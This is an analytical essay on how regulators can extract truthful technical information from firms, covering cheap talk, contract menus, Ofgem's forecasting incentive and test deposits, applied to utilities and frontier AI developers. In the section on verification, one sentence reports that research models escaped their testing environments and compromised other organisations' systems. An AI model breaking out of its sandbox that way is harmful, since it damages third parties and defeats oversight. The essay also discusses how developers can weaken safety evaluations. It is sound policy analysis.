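# Getting truthful technical information from regulated firms when regulators cannot verify it

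## Why a regulator has to rely on what the firm says

Regulation usually depends on technical facts. An energy regulator that caps electricity prices needs to know what electricity costs to produce, a medicines agency needs to know a drug's side effects, and an environmental agency needs to know what leaves a factory's chimney. The firm learns these facts first, because it runs the plant or pays for the trials, and often nobody else learns them at all. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the newest example. They find out before anyone else whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon, and governments that worry about those dangers start from what the developers tell them.

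Economists first worked on this problem for utilities. In explaining its economics prize for Jean Tirole, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) described a regulator that lacks complete knowledge of a monopoly's costs and production techniques. *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, describes how a monopoly can use that advantage to persuade the regulator that its costs are high, obtain a high price cap, then cut its costs and keep the difference for a few years. When the cap comes up for renewal, the monopoly claims high costs again.

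California's frontier AI law, SB 53, creates a similar dependence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims. European law grants stronger formal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). But the power to demand documents is of limited use to officials who do not know which documents exist.

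*Private information* is what the firm knows and the regulator does not. The firm's *type* is the private fact that matters for the regulator's decision, such as whether a utility has high or low costs, or whether an AI model is safe. *Soft information* is an unsupported claim that anyone could make whether or not it is true. *Hard evidence* is a record that the firm can withhold but cannot easily forge, such as a raw data file.

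The economist Joel Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) distinguish soft information from hard evidence using M(t), the set of messages that a firm of type t can send. Information is soft if M(t) is the same for every type, and hard if M(t) depends on t. The maker of a dangerous model can type "our model is safe" as easily as anyone, but only a firm with a clean test log can submit one, although any firm can submit nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cases where lying has no drawback for the liar to cases where lying is impossible. Most of what regulators receive falls between the two. For example, a signed statement is easy to falsify, but the signatory may go to prison for it.

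### What an AI evaluation produces

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. The tester picks a version of the model, gives it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and any tools the test allows, then records what happens. The test produces scores, transcripts and judgements about safeguards. A score is typically the share of tasks the model completed, and a transcript is the full log of what the model wrote and did. A judgement about safeguards might rest on whether a team of experts, trying hard, could get the model to help with something it should refuse.

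Transcripts come closest to hard evidence. Without them, a regulator has only the reported score. A judgement about safeguards also depends heavily on who tried to break them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome, and that a team's failure to find a problem does not imply that the risk is low.

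Two features of these tests give the developer a lot of discretion. One is *elicitation*, the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with further training, cleverer prompts or more computing time per answer. It also concedes that there will always be some way to raise the score, so there is no clear point at which a tester has done enough. Developers' written policies don't settle this either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's justification of its elicitation methods at 75%. The policy listed sensible techniques but gave little detail about the resources it assumed attackers would have, and the reviewers also wanted specifics such as the computing power spent on further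 training.

The other is the choice of version. Developers save a model repeatedly during training, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*. They may also test versions with different training or different safeguards. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gives separate results on influence campaigns for the finished model and for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such an operation on its own, and the finished model refused. The first result is about ability and the second is about willingness. Anthropic also released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available to a small number of trusted partners. A test of Fable 5 would therefore not show what Mythos 5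 can do.

### Lying, withholding, not looking and rigging the test

A regulator can be misinformed in four ways, and a rule that prevents one often does nothing to prevent the others.

The firm may lie, as a utility does when it overstates its costs. The natural answer is to penalize false statements, if someone can establish the truth later.

A firm can mislead a regulator with only true statements if it reports its good results and withholds the bad ones, as drug companies have done with clinical trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who rely on public information about AI evaluations usually cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A penalty for lying does not deter a firm from withholding results, but a duty to disclose them might.

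A firm may not know the answer itself. A duty to disclose test results reveals nothing about a developer that never runs the test, and may even give it a reason not to. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier laboratories consistently report their capability benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) but leave most safety benchmarks blank. A regulator cannot easily tell from a blank whether the developer hid an embarrassing result or never ran the test, and it would need a different rule for each.

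A firm may also run a real test and report the result accurately and in full, but mislead the regulator by choosing conditions that flatter the product. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that financial firms tend to game stress tests, which supervisors use to check whether a bank would survive a crisis, and predicts that AI firms will have similar leeway over the information they share. An AI developer could make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, pick a favourable checkpoint (a saved version of the model), or leave the safeguards on when the question is what the model could do without them. This can happen without a conscious plan. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

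### What "cannot verify" can mean

People often say that regulators cannot verify what AI developers tell them. The phrase covers several quite different situations.

Checking a firm's claims sometimes costs too much. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot build their own copy to see whether the developer described it correctly. Testing an existing model costs less, but it is becoming more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that larger security tests were becoming prohibitively expensive to build because of the computing they need. Cost is still the mildest obstacle, because a regulator that cannot afford to check every report can check some.

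Sometimes a firm's claim can be checked, but not quickly enough. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

A regulator with enough money and time may still lack technical skill. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research. Such an agency may receive the complete transcripts of an evaluation and still fail to recognize that the elicitation was weak.

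Regulators may also lack access to the evidence they need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that research models had got beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), credits the companies for disclosing this, but points out that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Even invited testers work largely on the developer's terms. If a company uses a model only internally, a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that an agency needs facts such as a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel the developer to supply them until it has jurisdiction.

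A regulator is in the worst position when there is no accepted way to measure what it needs to know. A utility's costs are at least recorded in a ledger, but there is no comparable figure for the danger of an AI model. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk and even harder to set a red line. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Existing tests also become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes the Stanford index as warning that tests "intended to be challenging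 for years are saturated in months", meaning that models soon score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them.

Without a shared measure, the developer uses its own. Martino Lena complains that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose that these are decisions. A bigger budget, more time, better staff and stronger legal powers would each remove one of the regulator's other obstacles, but none would provide a shared measure, and the developer itself may not know whether its system is safe.

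### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model. The developer knows whether the model is safe, but the regulator knows only that 20% of such models are unsafe.

| Type of model | Share | Gain from release | Harm from release | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | $100 million | none | +$100 million |
| Unsafe | 20% | $100 million | $300 million | −$200 million |

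The gain goes to the developer and counts once in society's total. The harm falls on other people.

A regulator that knows nothing more than the table has two options. Blocking every model yields 0. Approving every model yields, in millions of dollars per model,

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 80 − 40 = 40.

So the regulator approves. If it were fully informed, it would approve only the safe models, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80 per model. Knowing a model's type is therefore worth 40, which is also the most society should pay per model for any scheme that reveals it.

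Developers of safe models have a stake in this too. Approving every model is worthwhile only if the expected harm is less than the gain, which means fewer than one model in three can be unsafe. If 40% were unsafe, approving everything would yield an average of 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −20 million dollars per model. The regulator would block every model, and the developers of safe ones would lose $100 million each because they could not prove their models were safe.

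The regulator cannot learn whether a model is safe by asking its developer. Suppose the regulator promises to approve any developer that answers "safe" and to block any that answers "unsafe". The maker of a safe model answers "safe". The maker of an unsafe model does too, because that answer earns it $100 million and the honest one earns it nothing. Among the developers who say "safe", 20% still have unsafe models, so the regulator is back at 40. A longer questionnaire would not help, because both types would give whichever answers made approval most likely. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, lists this situation, in which the sender wants a yes whatever the truth is, among those where no message can be informative. Game theorists call the outcome babbling.

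The argument applies only to reassuring claims. A regulator should believe a developer that answered "unsafe", since in the example nobody gains by saying so falsely. The incidents that Holz describes are credible for roughly the same reason. But a regulator cannot be reassured when a company reports no incidents.

Babbling is the extreme case. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the two sides' interests differ only somewhat, the informed side can communicate, but only in coarse categories. Suppose a factory needs some number of tonnes of emission permits, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly what the factory needs, while the factory wants 10 tonnes more, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from what they want. If the regulator believed exact figures, the factory would add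 10 to its own, so exact figures cannot be credible. The factory can, however, credibly report "low" or "high", with the line between them at 30 tonnes. The regulator then grants the average need in the reported range, which is 15 tonnes for "low" and 65 for "high". A factory that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from either grant, so it is indifferent between them. Factories that need less prefer 15 and those that need more prefer 65, so they all report truthfully. If the factory wanted 25 extra tonnes instead of 10, the line would fall to zero and the regulator would learn nothing from the report.

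The developer in the release example is past that point because it wants approval whether or not its model is safe. If it had to pay for more than $100 million of the $300 million of harm, it would not want to release an unsafe model, and the regulator could find out whether the model is safe by asking.

Comparisons are a partial exception. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) study experts who have strong biases but know about more than one thing. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller of two goods tells a buyer only which is better. The buyer can believe this because the seller earns the same from either, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI developer might similarly tell an inspector truthfully which of two dangers worries it more, and the inspector could start there. But the inspector still would not know whether either danger is small enough to permit release.

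To learn whether a model is safe, the regulator has to deal with the $100 million that the maker of an unsafe model gains by answering "safe". It can reward honesty, so that the firm is at least as well off giving an honest answer as a false one. It can penalize false claims, by having the firm stake money on what it says or by fining it when an audit proves it wrong. Or it can use another source, such as the raw data, an outside auditor or a second informant, though an auditor whom the firm pays has its own reasons to say "safe".

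## Menus of contracts that make an honest forecast pay

Economists had mainly utilities in mind when they worked out how to make honesty profitable, because traditional regulation gave these firms little reason to cut costs or report them honestly. Under *cost-of-service regulation*, the regulator adds up the costs a firm reports, adds a fair return on its investors' money, and lets the firm charge prices that bring in the total. For example, a water company that reports costs of £100 million and is allowed a return of £10 million collects £110 million. If its managers find a way to run the network for £90 million, the regulator lowers prices at the next review and the company collects £100 million. Customers then get the saving while the company's profit stays at £10 million, so the managers have little reason to do the extra work.

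The company also has some reason to pad its costs. It might report costs it never incurred, which an accountant could catch. It might also spend money unnecessarily, on surplus staff or a generous contract with a sister company, and record that spending accurately.

A regulator can discourage waste by fixing the price in advance and letting the firm keep whatever it saves, but it has to guess the right price. A firm with unavoidably high costs goes bankrupt if the guess is too low, and customers overpay for years if it is too high. A *menu* reduces the need to guess. The regulator offers several contracts, designed so that firms with different costs prefer different ones, and learns about the firm from its choice.

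Economists use the *revelation principle* to narrow the search for a good menu. Suppose a regulator runs a complicated scheme with rounds of questions, bargaining and bonuses, and each type of firm does whatever earns it the most. The regulator could instead ask the firm its type and promise each type what it would have ended up with under that scheme. A low-cost firm that claimed to have high costs would then get what high-cost firms got before. It could already have had that by copying them and chose not to, so it has no reason to lie now. For any scheme, there is therefore an *incentive-compatible* one with the same results, in which the firm states its type and the truth is its most profitable answer.

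The principle does not guarantee that a useful scheme exists. If the regulator can only approve or block an AI model, as in the release example above, any incentive-compatible rule treats safe and unsafe models alike. The regulator needs to be able to vary something else, which for utilities is usually money.

### What an honest answer costs

David Baron and Roger Myerson published the standard model in 1982. Armstrong and Sappington's *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (2005) sets out a version with two types of firm, which is easy to work through with numbers.

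Suppose a firm sells 100 − p million units at a price of £p, and everyone knows this. Each unit costs either £20 or £40 to make, and there are no fixed costs. The firm knows which cost it has, but the regulator thinks the two equally likely and never learns the true one. The regulator can set the price and order a lump-sum payment between customers and the firm, in either direction.

A regulator that knew a firm's unit cost would set the price equal to it. If the regulator instead sets the price at whatever cost the firm reports, a firm with a unit cost of £20 will report £40, sell 60 million units at £20 above cost, and make £1,200 million.

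To get an honest answer, the regulator has to satisfy two constraints. The high-cost firm must at least break even, or it will refuse to operate. This is the participation constraint. The truth-telling constraint is that the low-cost firm must earn at least as much from its own contract as it would from the high-cost firm's:

R_L ≥ R_H + Δc × Q(p_H).

Here R_L and R_H are the profits of the low-cost and high-cost firms, Δc is the £20 difference in unit cost, and Q(p_H) is the number of units sold at the high-cost firm's price. The right-hand side is what the low-cost firm would earn by pretending to have high costs, which is the high-cost firm's profit plus £20 on every unit. Since R_H cannot fall below zero, the low-cost firm must earn a profit of at least £20 × Q(p_H). This is its *information rent*, the extra profit a regulator must leave a firm to make honesty worthwhile.

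The regulator cannot abolish the rent but can shrink it by reducing the number of units sold under the high-cost contract. It does this by deliberately setting that contract's price above cost. The best price is

p_H = c_H + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × Δc,

where c_H is the high unit cost, φ is the probability that the firm has low costs, and α is the value the regulator puts on £1 of profit compared with £1 for customers. If both φ and α are one half, the price is 40 + 1 × ½ × 20 = £50. The low-cost firm's price stays at £20, because the high-cost firm has no wish to imitate it and a distortion there would gain nothing.

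| Contract | Lump-sum payment | Low-cost firm's profit | High-cost firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of £20 | £1,000 million to the firm | £1,000 million | −£600 million |
| Price of £50 | £500 million from the firm | £1,000 million | 0 |

The high-cost firm chooses the £50 contract because the £20 contract would ruin it. The low-cost firm earns the same from both, so the regulator can add £1 to the £20 contract to make that firm prefer it.

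Raising the high-cost price from £40 to £50 cuts the firm's rent when costs are low from £1,200 million to £1,000 million. The regulator values moving that £200 million from the firm to customers at £100 million, because it counts profit at half. When costs are high, the increase wastes £50 million, because some customers who would have paid £40 no longer buy. High and low costs are equally likely, so the expected benefit is £50 million and the expected loss is £25 million.

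The value customers get beyond what they pay averages £1,975 million with this menu, compared with £1,800 million with a single price of £40. But the regulator has to keep its word. Once the firm has chosen the £50 contract, the regulator knows that the firm's costs are £40 and will be tempted to lower the price. If firms expect it to do so, the low-cost firm will pretend to have high costs.

The more likely the firm is to have low costs, the larger the distortion. If four firms in five had low costs, the formula would set the high-cost price at £80, twice the actual cost. If the regulator valued profit as highly as customers' savings (α = 1), there would be no distortion. It could pay the firm a sum equal to the whole benefit customers get from the product, and the firm would choose the efficient price without being asked about its costs, though it would also keep the entire benefit.

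In one special case, a firm has no incentive to lie about its costs. Suppose a firm can reach a unit cost of £20 only by buying expensive equipment, so that low unit costs go with high fixed costs. A firm that exaggerates its unit cost then has to understate its fixed cost. Armstrong and Sappington give the condition under which the incentives to exaggerate each cost cancel out. In this example, the equipment would have to add between £1,200 million and £1,600 million to fixed costs. The firm would then gain nothing by overstating or understating its unit cost, and the regulator could set each price equal to cost without leaving the firm any rent.

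### When the regulator can see the costs afterwards

Utility regulators usually see a firm's costs once the accounts are in, but they have more trouble seeing how hard its managers tried to reduce them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this in 1986. In Armstrong and Sappington's version, the firm can lower its unit cost through effort and spending that the regulator cannot observe, and an efficient firm needs less of both to reach any given unit cost.

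The regulator can now set the price equal to the unit cost it observes, so customers no longer pay an artificially high price. It limits the firm's rent by adjusting the cost target instead. Suppose an inefficient firm would need £50 million of effort to bring its unit cost down to £40, while an efficient firm would need £30 million. If the regulator pays £50 million to any firm that reaches £40, the efficient firm can keep £20 million as rent. The regulator can reduce this rent by asking less of the inefficient firm. To reach a unit cost of £45, the inefficient firm might need £35 million and the efficient firm £23 million, a difference of only £12 million. The regulator therefore demands full effort from a firm that says it is efficient and accepts a higher cost than necessary from one that says it is inefficient.

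A regulator can encourage honest forecasts by letting the firm choose between contracts that vary how much of any saving it keeps. A firm that expects to cut costs will accept a tight budget in exchange for a large share of the savings. A firm that doubts it can cut costs will prefer a looser budget and a smaller share, because a smaller share also means paying less of any overrun.

All these schemes rely on payments, but many regulators have no power to tax or subsidize the firms they oversee. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem without payments. They find that an ordinary price cap is the best policy under fairly broad conditions on demand and the spread of possible costs. In the example above, a cap of £40 lets both firms operate. The low-cost firm would like to charge £60, so it charges the full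 £40, as does the high-cost firm. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the price, and the low-cost firm keeps its £1,200 million.

Amador and Bagwell also find that the best cap can be so low that the highest-cost firms shut down. If three-quarters of firms in the example had low costs, a cap of £20 would do better on average than one of £40, even though a high-cost firm would supply nobody.

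### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Ofgem, the regulator of Britain's gas and electricity networks, used a menu of this kind for more than a decade. It called the scheme the Information Quality Incentive. Each company forecast its total spending for the coming price control, the period of several years for which Ofgem fixes its revenue. Ofgem made its own estimate, the baseline, and compared the two. The ratio determined the company's spending allowance, the share of any saving or overrun it would keep or bear (the incentive rate), and a fixed sum of additional income, which could be negative. The company's reward was

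incentive rate × (allowance − actual spending) + additional income.

Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reproduces the matrix for the transmission networks. In the selection below, the baseline is 100 and the last four rows give the company's reward.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive rate | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
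| Allowance | 100 | 102.50 | 105 | 107.50 |
| Additional income | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 | −1.81 |
| Spends 90 | 7.50 | 7.13 | 6.50 | 5.63 |
| Spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| Spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |

A company that forecasts 100 and spends 100 earns 0.50 × 0 + 2.50 = 2.50. If it forecasts 110 and still spends 100, it earns 0.475 × 2.50 + 1.19 = 2.38. The higher forecast brings a larger allowance, but the cut in additional income outweighs it. The same is true at other spending levels, so a company that expects to spend 110 or 120 also earns the most by forecasting that amount.

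An honest forecast pays the company only slightly more than a small exaggeration. The figures in the matrix imply that an inaccurate forecast costs the company 0.00125 times the square of the error. An error of 10 costs 0.12, or about an eighth of one per cent of the baseline, and an error of 5 costs 0.03.

By 2018, Ofgem could compare the forecasts for the price controls that began in 2013 with what companies then expected to spend. The forecasts were 22% too high in gas distribution, 20% in electricity transmission, 10% in electricity distribution and 3% in gas transmission. Ofgem had settled early with a few companies whose plans it considered especially good. In electricity distribution, those companies' forecasts were off by 1%, while the other companies' were 14% too high. In electricity transmission, the forecasts of companies that had not settled early were 23% too high.

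Ofgem concluded in its *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) that the incentive had not been fully effective, and noted that companies' forecasts had been too high over successive price controls. At a workshop that March, Ofgem estimated that accurate forecasts would have earned gas distributors roughly £45 million more and electricity distributors roughly £100 million.

The companies said instead that specific events since the forecasts had lowered their costs. Ofgem accepted that part of the gap could reflect greater efficiency. Utility Week, a trade magazine, reported that gas distributors were on course to spend £15.5 billion of a £17.6 billion allowance. It attributed the underspend partly to efficiency, partly to wrong estimates of costs such as replacing iron mains, and partly to mild winters that reduced repair bills.

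Underspending because of a mild winter says nothing about whether a forecast was honest, but underspending because of efficiency is harder to interpret. A company that may keep half of what it saves will probably find savings it had not foreseen, which makes an honest forecast look too high in hindsight. But a company that has seen this happen in one price control could allow for it in its next forecast, and the gap between forecasts and spending kept reappearing. Regulators cannot tell from spending figures alone whether a forecast was honest, because a padded forecast followed by ordinary management can produce the same accounts as an honest forecast followed by excellent management.

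### Why Ofgem dropped the menu

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gives several reasons for abandoning the incentive. The most damaging is that the baseline, Ofgem's estimate of what a company ought to spend, relied partly on information from the companies themselves. A company could therefore hope that a higher forecast would also raise the baseline.

In the matrix, a company that will spend 100 loses 0.12 if it forecasts 110 and the baseline stays at 100. But if the inflated forecast leads Ofgem to raise the baseline to 101, the company's reward rises from 2.50 to about 2.90. A rise in the baseline of a quarter of one per cent would offset the loss from exaggerating. An honest forecast is therefore the best choice only for a company that thinks it has practically no influence over the regulator's own estimate.

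Ofgem also doubted that companies tried to maximize their expected reward, as the theory assumes. Some may have preferred a high forecast because it reduced the risk of an overrun, even if it lowered their average profit. The scheme was hard to explain inside a company, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid staff for accurate forecasts. An engineer who prepares one part of a forecast may care more about having enough money for the work than about a small adjustment to the company's revenue.

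A stronger matrix would have helped only a little. Ofgem tested stronger versions and found that a company forecasting 15% above its actual costs would still lose only about 1% of its spending, assuming an accurate baseline. Under the transmission matrix above, the loss was 0.28%.

Most network companies wanted to keep the scheme in 2018. Some said it would have worked better if Ofgem had published the matrix before they wrote their plans. That complaint is fair, since an incentive cannot influence a forecast already made. Utility Week reported that SP Energy Networks called the scheme flawed but better than the alternative. Ofgem decided in May 2019 to drop it anyway, because earlier publication would not have made the baseline independent.

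Its replacement made the incentive rate depend on how well Ofgem could estimate costs itself. Ofgem provisionally set a rate of 50% for costs with a reliable independent benchmark, such as past spending or the result of a competitive tender, and 15% for the rest. Each company got a single rate, the weighted average of the two. If half of its costs had a reliable benchmark, it kept 32.5% of any saving. Two companies objected that this put the weakest incentive on uncertain costs, where good management could save the most. The objection has some merit, but Ofgem was also least able to tell a real saving from a padded forecast in those areas.

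A separate Business Plan Incentive rewarded or penalized companies for their plans. A company that forecast costs below an independent benchmark could earn a reward, provided the information helped Ofgem set allowances. A company that poorly justified its less certain costs lost 10% of the amount Ofgem removed.

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), which covers transmission and gas distribution from April 2026 to March 2031, keeps both parts in modified form. Companies still share savings and overruns with customers. The gas transmission company's share is 39%, while electricity transmission companies have a stepped rate. Ofgem now assesses business plans in three stages (completeness, costs and quality) and adjusts each company's return on equity by up to 0.6 percentage points.

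Ofgem now judges the companies' plans itself, using whatever independent evidence it has, instead of offering a menu that makes an accurate forecast the best choice. The result therefore depends on the quality of Ofgem's own models. In the draft decisions, Northern Gas Networks had a reward of 0.373 percentage points for costs that Ofgem had compared across companies. This became a penalty of 0.004 points after Ofgem received updated cost information and found an error in its model of gas distribution costs. The amounts are also modest. The largest final award was £26.1 million over five years, to the gas distributor Cadent, in a settlement that approved £28.7 billion of spending upfront across all the companies.

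### A menu for AI developers

The economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of contracts for AI in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he argues that current AI rules can themselves do harm. He says he works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because the legal risk was too great, even though the algorithms chose on merit better than people did.

His alternative has two tracks, according to a summary by aritang, in *WSJ Opinion*. A developer could accept full transparency to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter compliance. Or it could keep its information private and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm its system causes, whether or not it was careless. A safe developer should find the audit a small burden, while a risky one should fear exposure and choose liability. The regulator would then learn about the developer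 from its choice.

The release example from the previous section can test this. On the liability track, the developer of an unsafe model would gain $100 million from releasing it and pay $300 million for the harm, so it does not release the model. On the audit track, suppose the auditor detects half of all unsafe models. If failing the audit only means that the developer may not release the model, the developer gains by submitting an unsafe one, because it earns $100 million half the time and otherwise loses nothing. To make this unprofitable, the regulator would have to add a penalty of at least $100 million for failing.

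With that penalty in place, the menu works, but liability alone would also have kept the unsafe model off the market. The audit and the liability separate safe models from unsafe ones. The menu lets developers of safe models choose whichever track is cheaper for them, which is useful, particularly for a small company that cannot afford a long lawsuit.

The menu can also make things worse. Suppose the developer can lose only $60 million before it goes bankrupt. It can release the unsafe model on the liability track and expect a net gain of $40 million, while the victims bear most of the harm. A compulsory audit would have stopped half of such releases. The menu lets developers legally avoid the audit, and those with the most reason to do so are the ones whose models could cause far more damage than they could pay for.

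Liability also fails when a developer sincerely underestimates the danger. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is unsafe, while the regulator, with better evidence, thinks the chance is 40%. The developer expects to pay 0.1 × $300 million = $30 million in damages, so it releases the model for a gain of $100 million. On the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is $120 million, so the release is a mistake. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on harm fail because developers hold different beliefs about risk, which the regulator cannot observe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system may be released immediately or must undergo limited testing, and then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. The developer does not have to report its beliefs under this approach, provided the regulator has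 a test it can trust.

A menu cannot get information from a firm that does not have it. According to the summary of Fryer's proposal, some companies, such as start-ups still learning how their own systems behave, do not know which type they are.

### Which facts about AI could go on a menu

To use its menu, Ofgem had to be able to observe a company's actual spending later and adjust the company's regulated revenue. Few of the facts that matter about frontier AI can be checked against a later outcome or tied to a payment that a regulator can adjust.

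| What the developer knows | What the regulator could observe later | Payment it could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a safety measure or a training run | Invoices and accounts | A government contract, if there is one |
| How well the model will score on a specified test | The score, if someone else repeats the test | A fee or deposit |
| How often its safeguards will fail in use | Some failures, though the developer sees most of them first | A fee or fine |
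| How likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe | Almost nothing until it happens | Damages, up to what the developer can pay |

Menus of contracts are easiest to apply to costs. For example, a government that hires a developer to secure a model against theft could let it choose between a tight budget, with a large share of any savings, and a looser budget, with a smaller share. But the cost of a safeguard is rarely an AI regulator's main worry.

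Forecasts of test results look more promising. A regulator could ask a developer to predict how many of 1,000 standard attacks will get past its model's safeguards, then have outside testers run the attacks and pay the developer more the closer its prediction was. But if a low prediction wins permission to release the model early, the reward for accuracy has to exceed the value of that permission, which is $100 million in the release example. Under Ofgem's transmission matrix, a forecast 10% too high cost a company about 0.12% of its baseline. The same percentage of a $500 million development cost would be about $600,000. The regulator could remove this conflict by basing its decision on the later test, but it would then have little need for the prediction.

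A developer can also make its prediction come true without making the public safer, by predicting a low score for a dangerous ability and then putting little effort into drawing that ability out. When a utility spends less than its allowance, by contrast, customers usually share a real saving. The payment for an accurate prediction is therefore useful only if someone other than the developer controls the test.

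Catastrophic risk is the hardest kind of risk to cover with a menu of contracts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster and another has a 0.1% chance. Their chances of going five years without contributing to one are about 95% and 99.5%. A clean record therefore barely distinguishes them, although one is ten times as dangerous. A payment that depended on the record would have to be enormous to affect the developer's initial forecast.

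An AI regulator would also have a weaker baseline than Ofgem did. Ofgem had years of accounts from several companies doing similar work, and still could not estimate costs wholly independently of the companies. An AI regulator has no comparable record of past dangers to check a developer's forecast of how dangerous its next model will be, and much of its evidence comes from developers.

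## Making a firm stake money on its own test results

Ofgem's menu required an independent cost estimate to compare with each forecast. A regulator without one can instead tie the firm's payoff to a test. The firm pays to enter, someone tests the product, and the firm's return depends on the result, so the firm has reason to enter only if it expects to pass.

Suppose a safe AI model passes a test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.10, and that a licence to release the model is worth $100 million. Entering the test is worth $95 million on average to the developer of a safe model and $10 million to the developer of an unsafe one. If the entry fee is between those two figures, only the developer of the safe model expects to profit from entering. With a fee of $20 million, that developer expects to gain $75 million, and the developer of the unsafe model expects to lose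 $10 million.

In the release example, where 20% of models are unsafe, approving every model is worth $40 million per model, and perfect knowledge would be worth $80 million. The test without a fee would yield 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.10 × 200 = $72 million. The fee raises this to $76 million by deterring developers from submitting unsafe models. It adds little here because the example fixes the share of unsafe models. If testing were free, developers would have more reason to submit models they doubted.

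Retries weaken the scheme. If one fee buys ten independent attempts, an unsafe model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the fee must exceed about $65 million. The regulator could instead charge for each attempt, since each is still worth only $10 million to the developer of an unsafe model. It could also make the test harder, so that an unsafe model had a 1% chance of passing each attempt and a chance of just under 10% over ten. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus likewise conclude that, for research in general, regulators should correct for multiple tries to the extent that extra tries cost the researcher nothing.

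A deposit that the developer loses only if its model fails the test is cheaper for honest firms. If the developer gets one attempt at the test, a deposit of just over $11 million is enough to deter the developer of an unsafe model. A $20 million deposit would cost the developer of a safe model $1 million on average, because a safe model fails only 5% of the time.

### Drug approval as a bet

Drug companies already make this kind of bet, because they pay for their own clinical trials. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator can keep out every company it would want to keep out by committing to a test whose false-positive rate (the chance that a worthless product passes) equals the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. Tetenov estimates this rate at about 15% for an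 average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company's incentive to test an ineffective drug depends on how much approval is worth. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs do not work.

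The remedy is to cap what the company may earn according to the strength of the evidence, measured by an *e-value*. This is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. If the cap is the entry fee multiplied by the e-value, a company with a bad product cannot expect to make a profit. In the AI example, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing, so a score of 10 for a pass and 0 for a fail averages 0.10 × 10 = 1. A company that pays a $10 million fee and passes can therefore earn up to $100 million from its licence.

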